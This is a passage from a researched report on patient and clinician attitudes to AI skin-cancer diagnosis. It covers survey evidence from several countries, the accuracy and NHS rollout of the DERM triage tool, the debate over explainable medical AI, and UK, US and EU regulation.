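People who had already made up their minds mostly stuck to their answer, whether the AI was right or wrong. That protected them from the AI's mistakes, but they also ignored most of its good advice. The AI was right in 77% of cases overall, so they lost more than they gained. Four of the datasets included explanations, in 16 versions, and these didn't consistently help people tell good advice from bad. Independent judgements were more accurate in 11 of the 16 comparisons. They were less accurate in three, all from a test of fake hotel reviews, where people alone did hardly better than guessing and so made poor tie-breakers.

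This is a problem for clinicians who like to reach their own diagnosis before looking at the AI's answer, as many of the Australian interviewees did. Deciding first keeps doctors from simply following the AI, but it may also lead them to reject its advice when it is right. An explanation could in principle change their minds, but in the first study it hardly did. A second doctor who hasn't decided yet seems to judge the disagreement between the first doctor and the AI better.

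The simulation also grouped clinicians by how well they had done alone. On the skin images, the best third gained 8.4 points from the method compared with receiving advice, and the weakest third gained nothing. This doesn't show that only good doctors benefit, because some of the best third were probably lucky with their 15 images. The simulation reuses those lucky answers, while their answers with advice came from a later phase, so it overstates the gain for lucky clinicians and understates it for unlucky ones.

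These data are not enough to conclude that the method works in a clinic. Half of the test images were melanomas, and the simulation counted a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad. Having a second dermatologist review a third of all lesions would heavily burden a service already short of dermatologists, although the first doctor and the AI may disagree less often about ordinary, mostly harmless spots. The method also has no safeguard for a melanoma that both call harmless, because the second dermatologist never sees it.

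## How much human involvement patients want

Most people in the surveys so far wanted a clinician involved when AI assesses their skin, but that can mean several things. The clinician can examine the patient and make the diagnosis, using the AI's answer as one piece of information. The clinician can check the AI's result and overrule it if necessary, as in the NHS's second read. Or the clinician can only explain the result and answer questions, without reassessing the lesion. The conversation may feel much the same to the patient in all three cases, but in the last one nobody would notice if the AI had missed a melanoma.

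It is often unclear which role a survey question refers to, and many respondents have never had an AI assess their skin. Researchers in Basel and London questioned patients who had just had their moles photographed for an AI to assess.

### Patients in Basel who tried a dermatologist, two scanners and an app

In *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App* (2022), Jahn, Navarini and colleagues report on 114 patients at the University Hospital of Basel between January and June 2021. Of these, 59 had had melanoma and 55 were at high risk, for example because they had at least 100 moles or a strong family history.

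Each patient went through four examinations. A dermatologist first examined the skin without AI. Staff then photographed the moles with SkinVision, a phone app that sorts lesions into low, medium and high risk from ordinary close-up pictures. Two total-body photography systems then imaged the patient, one taking flat pictures and the other combining 92 photos into a 3D model. Both have AI that scores dermoscopic images of single moles. Finally, the dermatologist assessed the moles again with the two systems' scores and told the patient which lesions looked suspicious.

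The patients then filled in an anonymous questionnaire. The table combines both groups, whose answers were mostly similar.

| | Dermatologist | 3D photography | 2D photography | Phone app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called it trustworthy | 100% | 90% | 90% | 43% |
| Expected reliable results | 95% | 89% | 84% | 24% |
| Felt less afraid of skin cancer | 85% | 78% | 77% | 32% |

When asked how they would like their moles examined, 64% of the high-risk patients and 51% of the melanoma patients chose a dermatologist together with 3D photography. Three of the 114 patients chose a dermatologist with the app, and nobody chose the app alone. Given the sample size, up to about 3% of such patients could still want the app alone.

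Nearly all the patients (96%) believed that AI can improve a physician's diagnosis, and 59% wanted the physician to always consider its result.

The low ratings for the app are harder to interpret because the researchers didn't show patients its results for their moles, as it raised so many false alarms. A dermatologist did tell patients the results of the two scanners. Their trust in the scanners was therefore trust in an AI that a doctor had presented to them, while their distrust of the app came from what they already thought of phone apps. The 3D system also covers the whole body, which patients may value whether or not AI is involved.

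The patients' doubts about the app turned out to be reasonable. It flagged 224 of the 1,204 lesions as high risk, whereas the dermatologists suspected nine. The app and the dermatologists each caught five of the six melanomas in the study. With so few melanomas, the study is much better evidence about false alarms than about missed cancers. It tested a 2021 version of the app, and hospital staff took the pictures.

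Patients over 60 were about three times as likely to trust the app as younger ones, which the researchers had not expected. In the survey by Jagemann and colleagues, older respondents gave more weight to who does the screening. Neither sample is large, and the results don't justify assuming that older patients are the ones who insist on a human.

### What "dermatologist plus AI" meant in Basel

Under the study's rules, the scanners had more influence than the word "assistance" suggests. A high score from either scanner was enough to have a lesion removed, even if the dermatologist thought it harmless. A dermatologist's suspicion was also enough, so the AI could lead to additional removals but could not prevent one the dermatologist wanted.

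Under this rule, pathologists examined 61 lesions. Dermatologists had suspected nine of them, five of which were melanomas. The other 52 included one more melanoma, so patients had 51 more harmless lesions removed to find it. That corresponds to taking a biopsy when the chance of melanoma is just under 2%, slightly more cautious than the range of thresholds considered relevant in PROVE-AI. One melanoma is too few for a reliable ratio, but patients who ask for both a dermatologist and an AI may not realise that this means more surgery.

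A larger study from the same hospital, *Patient and dermatologists' perspectives on augmented intelligence for melanoma screening* (2024), compared the views of 205 patients with those of eight dermatologists. It ran through the whole of 2021, so some of its patients were probably also in the first study. HCPLive's *Dermatologists, Patients Divided on Augmented Intelligence for Melanoma Screening* reports the results. Patients rated how safe they felt with each kind of examination from 0 to 10:

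- 9.5 for a dermatologist with AI
- 9.1 for a dermatologist alone
- 7.7 for AI alone

Adding a dermatologist to the AI raised the score by 1.8 points. Adding AI to the dermatologist raised it by 0.4, though dermatologists already scored 9.1, which left little room for a larger gain. Even so, 83.4% of patients preferred AI-assisted screening to screening by a dermatologist alone or AI alone.

The dermatologists were also positive, and were highly confident in the AI's results in 90.2% of cases for the 3D system and 96.1% for the 2D system. They probably answered once per patient, as they had in the first study, because these percentages match 185 and 197 of the 205 patients' screenings. HCPLive presents the percentages as shares of the dermatologists, which is impossible with only eight dermatologists.

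On this reading, the dermatologists thought AI had improved their accuracy in 68.3% of screenings, whereas 95.5% of patients thought AI makes diagnosis more accurate. The dermatologists would have trusted a benign AI result over their own suspicion of cancer in only three screenings (1.5%). The Australian dermatologists in the interviews behaved the same way. Patients who trust the combination of doctor and AI therefore mostly get the doctor's judgement with some extra warnings, and the AI very rarely spares them a biopsy the doctor wanted.

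### London patients who would rather not wait

The Basel patients already had regular appointments with a dermatologist. Patients who must wait to see one may be more willing to accept a computer, and a survey at Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London included questions about this. In Kawsar, Hussain and colleagues (2023), *Patient perspectives of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, 268 patients referred by GPs for suspected skin cancer rated statements from 0 (disagree) to 100 (agree). Staff had photographed their lesions for DERM, but neither the patients nor their dermatologists saw its result. The respondents were 38% of the patients in the trial, which ran from February 2020 to August 2021.

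| Statement | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| It is a good idea for computers to assess the photographs and so help the GP | 85 | 65–100 |
| I would rather have a computer assess my skin than wait weeks to see a dermatologist in person | 70 | 50–97.5 |
| I would have preferred to see a dermatologist face to face | 50 | 25–80 |
| I feel more confident in a dermatologist's diagnosis than in a computer's | 50 | 50–75 |
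| The prospect of a computer assessing my lesions made me uncomfortable | 10 | 0–46 |

The typical patient was neutral between a computer and a face-to-face appointment when the statement didn't mention a wait, and leaned towards the computer when it did. The comparison is rough because the two statements are worded differently, but it agrees with the German part-worths, where a long wait cancelled most of a physician's advantage.

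Skin Analytics, which makes DERM, summarised the same answers by saying that 62% would rather have a computer assess their skin than wait weeks, Medical Device Network reported. Company employees co-wrote the published study. The 62% is probably the share who scored above 50, which the study counts as agreement. If so, many of the remaining 38% were undecided, since no more than about a quarter scored below 50.

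The statement also left out the option these patients had, which was for a dermatologist to judge their photographs remotely. Of the patients, 84% said the time between seeing their GP and going to the photography clinic was about right. The 62% therefore preferred a computer to a long wait that most of them had not experienced. They did not say they preferred it to a dermatologist who looks at the photographs within a reasonable time.

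The published paper concludes that patients accept AI as support for clinicians and that its use without them needs further study. Neil Daly, the company's chief executive, told Medical Device Network that speed was patients' principal concern, but the questionnaire can't support that because it didn't ask patients to rank their concerns.

Patients whom the hospital sent for a biopsy or urgent follow-up were also more confident in computers helping doctors with diagnosis and treatment (scoring about 75) than those it discharged (about 62). Kawsar and colleagues suggest that people accept new technology more readily when they feel that someone is actively managing their condition. If so, this is a difficulty for autonomous use, because the patients DERM now discharges without a dermatologist are like the less confident group.

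Only six respondents had one of the three darkest skin types. Their scores on some statements were much lower, but with so few people this may mean little.

### Apps that people use alone

Patients who use skin cancer apps at home usually do so without a clinician. In *Patient Attitudes and Their Awareness Towards Skin Cancer–Related Apps*, an older survey, 76.1% of patients said that apps cannot replace a physician's skin cancer screening, while 42.6% thought that apps could supplement or support it. Only two of 197 patients had ever used such an app.

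Gaube, Biebl and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing preferences for skin cancer screening*, tested whether 1,591 people in the US preferred an app or a dermatologist, then repeated the experiment with another 308. The options also differed in cost, expertise, privacy policy and "result details". Respondents had to choose one of the options, so the experiments don't show how many would rather have no screening.

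Whether the provider was an app or a dermatologist mattered most, and respondents chose the dermatologist more often. Cost, expertise and privacy policy also had significant effects. The study's abstract doesn't list result details among the significant features. Result details are the closest thing in these experiments to an explanation, so this is weak evidence that people choosing between an app and a doctor don't give explanation much weight. It is weak because a more detailed result need not include any reasons, and could just give a percentage instead of "low risk".

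Respondents rated the dermatologist higher for trust, accuracy and quality even when they had chosen the app. Many of those who chose the app presumably did so because it was cheaper or more convenient. People who mistrusted medicine more also chose the app more often. A doctor's involvement may reassure them less than it does most patients, and surveys that recruit in hospitals will tend to miss them.

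European Medical Journal's *AI Skin Cancer Detection Apps Gain Value with Dermatologist Input* (2026) reports on a Dutch study in which 1,953 people said how much they would pay for three ways of checking a lesion. The median was €5 for an AI app alone, €20 for the app with a teledermatologist, and €50 for seeing a dermatologist in person.

These amounts are hypothetical, and only 17% of those invited completed the questionnaire, between August 2022 and February 2023. People could also offer low amounts for different reasons. Some didn't trust AI, some thought the app added little, and others believed that health care should be free, so they might offer nothing for a check they valued highly. The ranking of the three services is more informative than the amounts, because the same people valued all three and a general objection to paying should affect each one.

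People would pay €15 more for a remote dermatologist than for the app, and another €30 to see one in person. The German part-worths showed a similar split. Since a dermatologist judges the lesion either way, much of the extra €45 is for something other than a human diagnosis. People may value the conversation, or believe, often correctly, that a doctor sees more in the room than in a photograph.

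A recent test gives people reason to be wary of using an app alone. On 1 December 2026 the *Annals of Internal Medicine* published a Northwestern Medicine test of ten apps on photographs from nearly 200 patients. None met both of the researchers' accuracy benchmarks, and one missed all 20 biopsy-confirmed melanomas, according to ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026). Even allowing for chance, that app probably catches fewer than about one in six melanomas. Angela Lamb, a dermatologist not involved in the study, told ABC News that such apps can give false reassurance or make people overly anxious, and that people should not rely on them for diagnosis or to decide what needs attention.

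At a 2026 congress, Marlies Wakkee of Erasmus MC in Rotterdam presented a comparison of people who had a skin cancer app with a control group. MDedge reports that the app users were not diagnosed with more skin cancers but were more likely to see a doctor about benign lesions. Wakkee had expected more cancer diagnoses among them, and suggested that the control group may have been unusually motivated to have suspicious growths checked. If the result holds up, giving people an app to use alone doesn't remove clinicians from the process, because users still go to see them.

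### American patients and what their clinicians expect

A Gallup poll published in November 2026 asked Americans about AI and clinical decisions in general. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that more than half were comfortable with AI deciding on diagnosis and treatment, provided that a clinician could check and overrule its decisions. *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 36% of primary care clinicians believed their patients were comfortable with such decisions, 20 points below the share who said they were.

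Yesil concludes that clinicians severely underestimate patients' comfort with AI, but the two percentages measure different things. One is the share of patients who are comfortable, and the other is the share of clinicians who think patients are. If 56% of patients are comfortable, a clinician who believes most are not is only slightly wrong. Clinicians might also have been thinking of AI without the safeguard that the patients' answers depended on.

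*Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a less favourable result from a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026. Of these, 60% were uncomfortable with their own doctor using AI for things like diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. These figures are close to what the clinicians in the Gallup poll believed about their patients.

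The wording probably explains much of the difference. Pew asked about a doctor who uses AI, so a human is presumably in charge, but only Gallup specified that the doctor reviews the AI's answer. If so, being told explicitly that a clinician can overrule the AI matters more to people than knowing that a doctor is involved. The polls also differed in other ways, so only an experiment that varies the wording within one sample could confirm this.

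Pew also asked about eight tasks and let people choose between AI alone, AI with a final human review, and no AI. For translating between patients and staff, 52% accepted AI with a review and 26% accepted it alone. About half or more accepted AI with a review for analysing and explaining scans and lab tests. Few accepted AI making a diagnosis by itself. People seem to want more human involvement as the consequences of a mistake grow, even when AI does the task well.

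### What people would trade for a clinician

Few people in these studies preferred AI alone when they could see a dermatologist just as quickly and at the same cost. In practice, a dermatologist often takes longer to see or costs more, and the preference for one then weakens or reverses. The London patients leaned towards the computer when the alternative was to wait weeks. Lower cost led some Americans to favour an app even though they thought it was less accurate.

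Part of the preference for a human is a belief that dermatologists are more accurate. Gaube and colleagues' respondents thought so, as did the Basel patients when they compared a dermatologist with a phone app. If people learned that a particular AI was as accurate as a dermatologist, some would presumably stop paying extra for the dermatologist, but others would not. In the American rash survey, a clinician's presence affected people's choices more than improving the AI from a GP's level to better than a specialist's.

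How people would otherwise have their skin checked also matters. The Basel patients compared AI with a hospital dermatologist who sees them every 3 to 12 months. Someone with no dermatologist nearby realistically has to choose between an app, a GP and doing nothing, and none of these studies offered that choice.

### A clinician who decides, checks or only talks

The evidence is clearest that patients want a clinician to decide. Nearly three quarters of the hospital patients in the 43-country survey wanted AI and physicians to diagnose together, with the physician deciding, and the Basel patients favoured a screening in which a dermatologist examined them in person. This arrangement is also the most expensive, because a dermatologist has to see everybody, and it leaves the least room for AI to shorten the queue.

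Checking seems to satisfy many people too. Adding a remote dermatologist raised the amount the Dutch respondents would pay from €5 to €20, and the Gallup poll suggests that a clinician's power to overrule the AI is enough for over half of Americans. But a clinician who can review a result may not do so. In English hospitals that use DERM autonomously, clinicians don't review most of the lesions it labels benign, the group that will include any cancers it misses. A patient who hears that "doctors review the AI's results" could easily assume that they review benign results too.

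A clinician's check can also be less thorough than it sounds. A remote dermatologist can't see lesions that nobody photographed. In the 2024 melanoma experiment, dermatologists agreed with most of the AI's wrong answers when they saw those answers first, so a clinician who reviews the AI's conclusion protects patients less than one who judges the picture independently.

There is only indirect evidence on the value of a clinician who talks to patients but does not diagnose them. Dutch and German respondents may have valued seeing a doctor in person partly for the conversation. In Basel, a dermatologist's examination reduced the fear of skin cancer for 85% of patients, though that examination included a diagnosis. The British respondents who preferred AI in GP surgeries wanted to be able to speak to a clinician about their lesion, and jurors in the kidney scenario accepted a match that the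 AI could not explain as long as a doctor talked to the patient. In Pew's survey of Americans, 47% expected AI to make the relationship between patients and doctors worse and 10% expected it to improve (Pasquini, 2026).

None of these studies asked people to choose between a clinician who checks the AI's result but never meets them and one who talks to them but doesn't check it. The American rash survey came closest. Its respondents read only that a clinician was "present", so they may have imagined either. A nurse who reads out the AI's result might satisfy patients who mainly wanted someone to answer their questions, and a health service could offer that without a dermatologist. But patients who imagined someone checking the diagnosis would have little reason to be satisfied.

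## What the preferences ask of designers, clinics and regulators

NHS England is preparing to buy AI tools that triage skin lesions after an urgent referral. It consulted suppliers until February 2026 and expected to publish the tender on 1 January 2027, for a one-year contract from April. A buyer can use a tender to require suppliers to meet patients' and doctors' preferences.

### Requirements and the evidence for them

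The table lists six conditions that the preferences support.

| Requirement | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Report missed cancers and false alarms separately | GPs, patients and the public all cared most about missed cancers in the University of Bristol survey | Strong |
| Report both errors for each skin tone | The same respondents strongly supported testing on many skin tones, and most studies find lower accuracy on darker skin | Strong |
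| Keep a clinician reachable | Most people in nearly every survey wanted a clinician involved | Strong, but not on what the clinician should do |
| Distinguish several diagnoses | German dermatologists thought "melanoma or nevus" was not enough | Weak (115 dermatologists in one survey) |
| Show criteria and image regions | Both German groups liked this explanation best, but it added little or no accuracy in experiments | Strong as a wish, weak as a safety measure |
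| State the system's limitations | 90% of Australian dermatologists wanted to know them, and disclosure slightly improved lay users' trust calibration | Strong for dermatologists, weak for patients |

A buyer of an AI such as DERM needs to know both how many skin cancers it misses and how many harmless lesions it flags. Stanciuc reports that, by Skin Analytics' own monitoring, DERM finds about 98% of skin cancers and is right 99.5% of the time when it rules cancer out. The 99.5% should be compared with 94%, which is how often a hospital would be right if it discharged urgent referrals at random, since only 6% of them have skin cancer. If DERM discharged a third of 10,000 patients and was wrong about 0.5% of those it discharged, about 17 people would be sent away with skin cancer. Neither the 98% nor the 99.5% shows how many harmless lesions DERM flags. A buyer could ask for both counts per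 1,000 referred patients, at the threshold the hospital will use, with melanomas counted separately.

Results by skin tone should state how many cancers they are based on. If a test misses none of n cancers, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) (at 95% confidence), which is 45% for 5 cancers and 5% for 59. People from Black and Asian ethnic groups receive fewer than one in 200 of the UK's skin cancer diagnoses, so a service would have to find at least 12,000 cancers for 59 of them to be in these groups. Skin Analytics says DERM has found more than 25,000. Pooled records from all the hospitals that use it might therefore come close to settling how often DERM misses cancers in darker skin, if staff recorded skin type.

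An AI that recognises more diagnoses could help patients who don't have cancer, as well as tell several cancers apart. DERM recognises only six types of benign lesion and two types of pre-cancer. Experts advising NICE worried about people whose spot turns out to be something else, such as an inflammatory condition. A dermatologist would usually name and treat it at the first appointment, whereas an AI that only rules out cancer can leave the patient undiagnosed and waiting for another appointment. The German survey didn't ask patients how many diagnoses an AI should distinguish.

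Explanations should differ for doctors and patients. According to Hekler and Buettner, doctors want to know whether an AI's answer makes clinical sense, and patients want to know what it means for their health and treatment. Neither group has much use for a description of how the AI computed its answer. For a patient with a benign result, the most useful explanation would probably say what the spot is likely to be, which changes to watch for and whom to contact if they appear. Diagnostic criteria and outlined regions of the image suit dermatologists better, but buyers should ask for evidence that these features help before paying extra for them.

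A label could tell patients about an AI's limitations before they agree to the test. The American rash survey suggests that it should include the AI's performance, its regulatory approval and whether its training data are representative, since good performance, approval and representative data all made people more willing to use an AI. Disclosing skewed data seems to do a developer little harm, since it put respondents off no more than saying nothing about the data.

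Workshops with people whom surveys often miss also support giving patients access to a clinician. In June 2026, the UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), published the *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Research Engagement Report*. It describes online workshops with 26 young people, unpaid carers and people with a learning disability. All three groups wanted to be able to speak to a person and to opt out of AI. The workshops can't show how common these preferences are, but the findings match those of the larger surveys.

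### Does a medical AI have to explain itself?

More than a third of patients and dermatologists in the 2024 German survey ruled out AI that doesn't explain individual cases. But philosophers, doctors and computer scientists disagree about whether hospitals and regulators should insist on explanations.

Supporters of explainable AI argue that patients can't properly consent to a decision or contest it without knowing the reasons for it, and that doctors who see an AI's reasons can notice when it is wrong. Thomas Ploug, who led the Danish survey, and Søren Holm argued in 2020 that patients should be able to contest an AI's diagnosis. They would tell patients which data the system uses, how it might be biased, how well it performs and how the work is divided between the system and doctors. Most of this information is about the system as a whole, not one patient's lesion.

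The philosopher Alex John London took the opposite side in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Like the AI researchers in the British interviews, London notes that doctors use medicines without knowing how they work, as they did with aspirin for decades and still do with lithium. They have also adopted treatments because the mechanism sounded plausible, then found that the treatments did not help. London concludes that carefully testing whether a system works protects patients better than explaining its reasoning, and that choosing an explainable system over a more accurate one can harm them.

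In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) criticised after-the-fact explanations such as saliency maps. Doctors tend to assume that the AI saw in a highlighted region what they would have looked for there, so a map can reassure them even when the AI relied on something irrelevant. Ghassemi and colleagues think developers can use these methods to find faults across many images, but for decisions about a single patient, Ghassemi and colleagues would rely on thorough testing in different populations.

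One reply is that AI rarely gets the testing this position depends on. Hekler and Buettner cite an analysis of 521 AI devices authorised in the US, which found that developers had tested only 22 in randomised trials. But this is a reason to demand better trials, since explanations are a poor substitute for them.

A doctor can't tell from an AI's average accuracy whether it is wrong about the mole in front of them, and explanations haven't solved this problem so far. In the first experiment by the DKFZ group, clinicians agreed with the AI's wrong answers slightly more often when they saw explanations. A well-calibrated reliability score addresses the problem more directly.

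In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin offered a third reply, arguing for models that people can follow from the start instead of explanations of opaque ones. Rudin argued that this can often be done without losing accuracy. The criteria-based DKFZ system supports the claim about accuracy, since it was as accurate as an ordinary network. This approach answers much of the objection that an explanation may misdescribe the AI, but it doesn't show that clinicians make better decisions with the explanation.

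Evidence on whether explanations increase clinicians' trust in AI is mixed. Hekler and Buettner describe a review of ten studies, in which explanations increased trust in five and made no significant difference in three. In the other two, the effect depended on how complex and coherent the explanation was. Even in the five positive studies, the increase is beneficial only if it brought clinicians' trust closer to what the AI's reliability warrants.

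The evidence so far favours London and Ghassemi's side on catching errors. The two sides are closer on consent than they seem, because a good trial would measure most of what Ploug and Holm would tell patients. The best remaining reason to explain a single result is that a patient who goes home to watch a mole needs to know what to look for, though none of the experiments tested that benefit.

### How far preferences should bind

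Some preferences rest on a false belief. A patient might want a heat map, for example, because she thinks it will stop her doctor from following a wrong answer from the AI. Experiments don't support this, so a hospital that bought heat maps for that reason would be paying for reassurance. Having a second dermatologist judge the picture independently would probably serve her aim better. Another patient may want reasons because he thinks people deserve them when a decision affects their health. Accuracy studies can't show that he is mistaken, so a health service has to decide how much weight to give his wish.

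Even when patients' wishes are mistaken, overriding them can do harm if people then refuse a good test. Skin Analytics expects DERM to free about 27,000 appointments a year in the South East of England. In Germany, 37% of patients ruled out AI without case-by-case explanations. If the same share declined DERM, it would free only about 17,000. Nobody knows how many would decline, since choice surveys have predicted refusals little better than chance. English patients who decline can presumably still see a dermatologist, so their refusal would mostly take up the service's time. In a place without dermatologists, refusing could mean that nobody checks the mole.

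People's preferences also affect other patients. Someone who insists on a face-to-face appointment takes it from another patient, perhaps one with severe psoriasis. And a majority can't accept worse results on behalf of a minority. If most people were content with an AI that worked less well on dark skin, that would not justify using it on people with dark skin.

Preferences that people form after hearing evidence deserve more weight than quick answers to a poll. In spring 2026, 78 members of the public discussed AI regulation in workshops in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff. Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* reports that participants put accuracy first and wanted human oversight for high-risk uses such as diagnosis. They valued speed only once both were assured. They generally expected AI to be at least as good as the relevant clinician. Many respondents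 to a poll of 2,214 UK adults, also described by the MHRA, set a higher standard, wanting AI to be at least as safe as the best professionals.

The polls, like the workshops, found that people would accept slower adoption in return for stronger checks. In Social Care Today's *Health Foundation survey on attitudes to tech in health care* (2026), people favoured human checks and strong evidence over faster benefits by about 70% to 30%. King's Health Partners (2026) found that 76% wanted official approval of AI tools for patient care even if it slowed adoption, while 17% would let doctors choose freely. These results need not conflict with the views of the London patients who would rather have a computer than wait weeks. Those patients were thinking about their own appointment, and a person can want strict rules for everyone and still take the quicker option for themselves.

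### DERM as a test case

In hospitals that use DERM autonomously, it discharges patients from the urgent pathway without a clinician's review. At Chelsea and Westminster in London, DERM had assessed nearly 6,000 patients by late 2023, and 20% went home without a hospital dermatologist's review, according to Digital Health's *Chelsea and Westminster patients confident in AI skin cancer assessments* (2023). Stanciuc reports that 25 NHS trusts use DERM and that the three-year rollout in the South East will cover another 9 million people. Skin Analytics expects up to a third of urgent referrals there to leave the pathway early, though the same announcement also gives 40%.

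Whether DERM is as good as the relevant clinician depends on which clinician it replaces. NICE reviewed two studies that compared them directly.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| DERM (first study) | 94.0% | 73.3% |
| Remote dermatologists (first study) | 97.0% | 71.9% |
| DERM (second study) | 96.0% | 45.0% |
| Dermatologists in person (second study) | 93.8% | 77.4% |

DERM did about as well as remote dermatologists, the usual alternative in hospitals that already use teledermatology. Compared with dermatologists who saw patients in person, it caught about as many cancers but raised far more false alarms. Neither study formally tested whether DERM was equivalent to the dermatologists. In the first, its sensitivity could plausibly be between 85% and 98%, so the study can't rule out that DERM misses several more cancers in every hundred than they do. NICE's committee found no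 evidence that DERM misses more, but that doesn't prove it misses no more.

Two sets of published estimates give a rough idea of the appointments and money needed to find each extra cancer with a second read. NICE's external assessors thought that a professional's review could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* estimates that, for a trust with 10,000 urgent referrals, autonomous use saves about 900 dermatologist appointments and £60,000 compared with a second read. About 600 of the 10,000 patients would have skin cancer, and perhaps 450 of them would have a lesion that DERM can assess. A second read would then catch 13 or 14 more cancers, each requiring about 65 appointments and £4,400. If DERM's sensitivity is already 98%, as the company now reports, each extra cancer found would require more of both.

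Reviewers are also cautious, which uses up much of the time DERM is meant to save. At two trusts, they overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges that DERM had proposed. Respondents put so much weight on missed cancers that many would probably accept 65 appointments to catch one, although none of the surveys asked them this. Their answer might depend on the type of cancer. The four that a reviewer caught at the hospital in the North West were basal and squamous cell carcinomas, not melanomas.

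NHS England recommends that hospitals inform patients and get their consent before DERM analyses the pictures, and it has written a consent form and leaflets that hospitals can adapt. Patients also receive advice with a benign result to seek help if the spot changes or worries them. NICE's experts wanted patients to know how DERM's waiting times and accuracy compare with a dermatologist's, so that they can decide whether to accept it. Because people feel strongly about human checks, the consent form should also state plainly whether a clinician will look at a picture that DERM labels benign.

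NICE's lay members preferred to have a suspicious lesion examined in person and were uneasy about AI being used without a professional's review. They feared that people who don't trust a benign result from AI will go back to their GP, which would undo some of the reduction in the health service's workload. Patients who had been offered DERM were happier. In interviews, 21 of them said they were highly satisfied, mainly because it was quick, though some said that a professional's review mattered to them.

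NICE requires Skin Analytics to confirm each year of the three-year period that it is collecting evidence. NICE also tells hospitals to monitor DERM's accuracy and add safeguards where necessary, besides the second read for patients with black or brown skin. Skin Analytics describes these safeguards as guidance that hospitals can consider locally, and says that individual hospitals need not join the evidence collection. Its software can automatically send a clinician the cases of patients with the two darkest skin types whom DERM would otherwise discharge. These are typically 2% to 4% of patients, so this safeguard adds little work and hospitals have little reason to skip it.

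Hospitals are adopting AI triage before the evidence is complete. NICE's three-year evidence-gathering period ends in spring 2028, but the South East rollout continues into 2029. The government's ten-year health plan expects AI triage to be standard in dermatology by 2028 to 2029, subject to NICE's approval. If the evidence is poor, NICE would have to advise against a tool that many hospitals have already organised their clinics around.

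In June 2026 Skin Analytics (2026) announced DERM Zero, which is certified to assess lesions autonomously from a standard smartphone. NICE's guidance covers pictures taken through a dermoscopic lens in a hospital's teledermatology service, and its committee noted that DERM's accuracy relies on trained staff taking good photographs. Evidence from hospitals therefore can't be assumed to apply to ordinary phone pictures. The British respondents also preferred AI in a GP surgery to AI used alone at home.

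### What the law requires

DERM has a class III CE mark, the certification for the highest-risk medical devices, which allows it to work without a clinician. Of the 761 responses to the MHRA's call for evidence on British rules for medical AI, 73% disagreed that the rules are sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). Among patients and members of the public, 77% found the rules too loose or somewhat loose, while 65% of industry respondents found them too restrictive or somewhat restrictive. Respondents chose to take part, so these percentages don't represent the population.

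The public asked for less explanation than the German patients did. People in the MHRA's workshops put accountability for harm ahead of technical explanations, and the Danish survey also found that responsibility mattered more than explanation. Adults in the poll of 2,214 put patient safety, accountability and explainability ahead of innovation and speed in regulation. But the law is least clear on liability. Companies at one of the MHRA's meetings worried that doctors could become "liability sinks", who take the blame for errors that a machine or its maker caused. When DERM discharges a patient on its own, no doctor has judged the lesion, and responsibility could fall on the hospital, the company or both.

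The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), it wants new AI models to start under close supervision and receive fuller authorisation based on their results. It also recommends continuous monitoring, stronger enforcement powers, a proportionate way of telling patients when AI is used in their care, and a public search tool for safety information on each device, including incidents. The government has promised a formal response to these proposals. The Health Foundation ran the public workshops with Ipsos. Its report, *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026), describes public support for medical AI as conditional on accuracy and human oversight.

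The US Food and Drug Administration doesn't require explanations. In its draft guidance of January 2025, the agency calls transparency and explainability "important factors", as Hekler and Buettner note, but emphasizes monitoring devices after approval more. About 97% of AI devices reach the American market because they are similar to an existing device, a route that doesn't focus on proof of clinical benefit. The agency is stricter about performance in its 2026 order on skin cancer devices, which requires a comparison of doctors with and without the device.

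The EU's AI Act treats most medical AI as high-risk. Article 13 requires instructions that cover the system's accuracy, limitations, known risks and performance for specific groups of patients. The instructions must also describe any technical means the system has of explaining its output, but the Act doesn't require a heat map or any other particular explanation. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system, understand its limits and override or stop it. It doesn't require a clinician to check every result, so it doesn't by itself rule out autonomous use. These duties are not yet in force for AI in medical devices. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies them from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028.

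Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk AI, but only for uses on a list that includes credit scoring and emergency triage. Medical devices are high-risk under a different part of the Act. If a bank uses AI to help reject a loan application, the applicant will therefore be able to demand an explanation under the Act, but a patient whom a hospital sends home because of an AI's result generally won't. Data protection law in the EU and the UK may help that patient, because it gives people safeguards such as human review when a significant decision about them is fully automated. A discharge that no clinician has reviewed could well count as fully automated.
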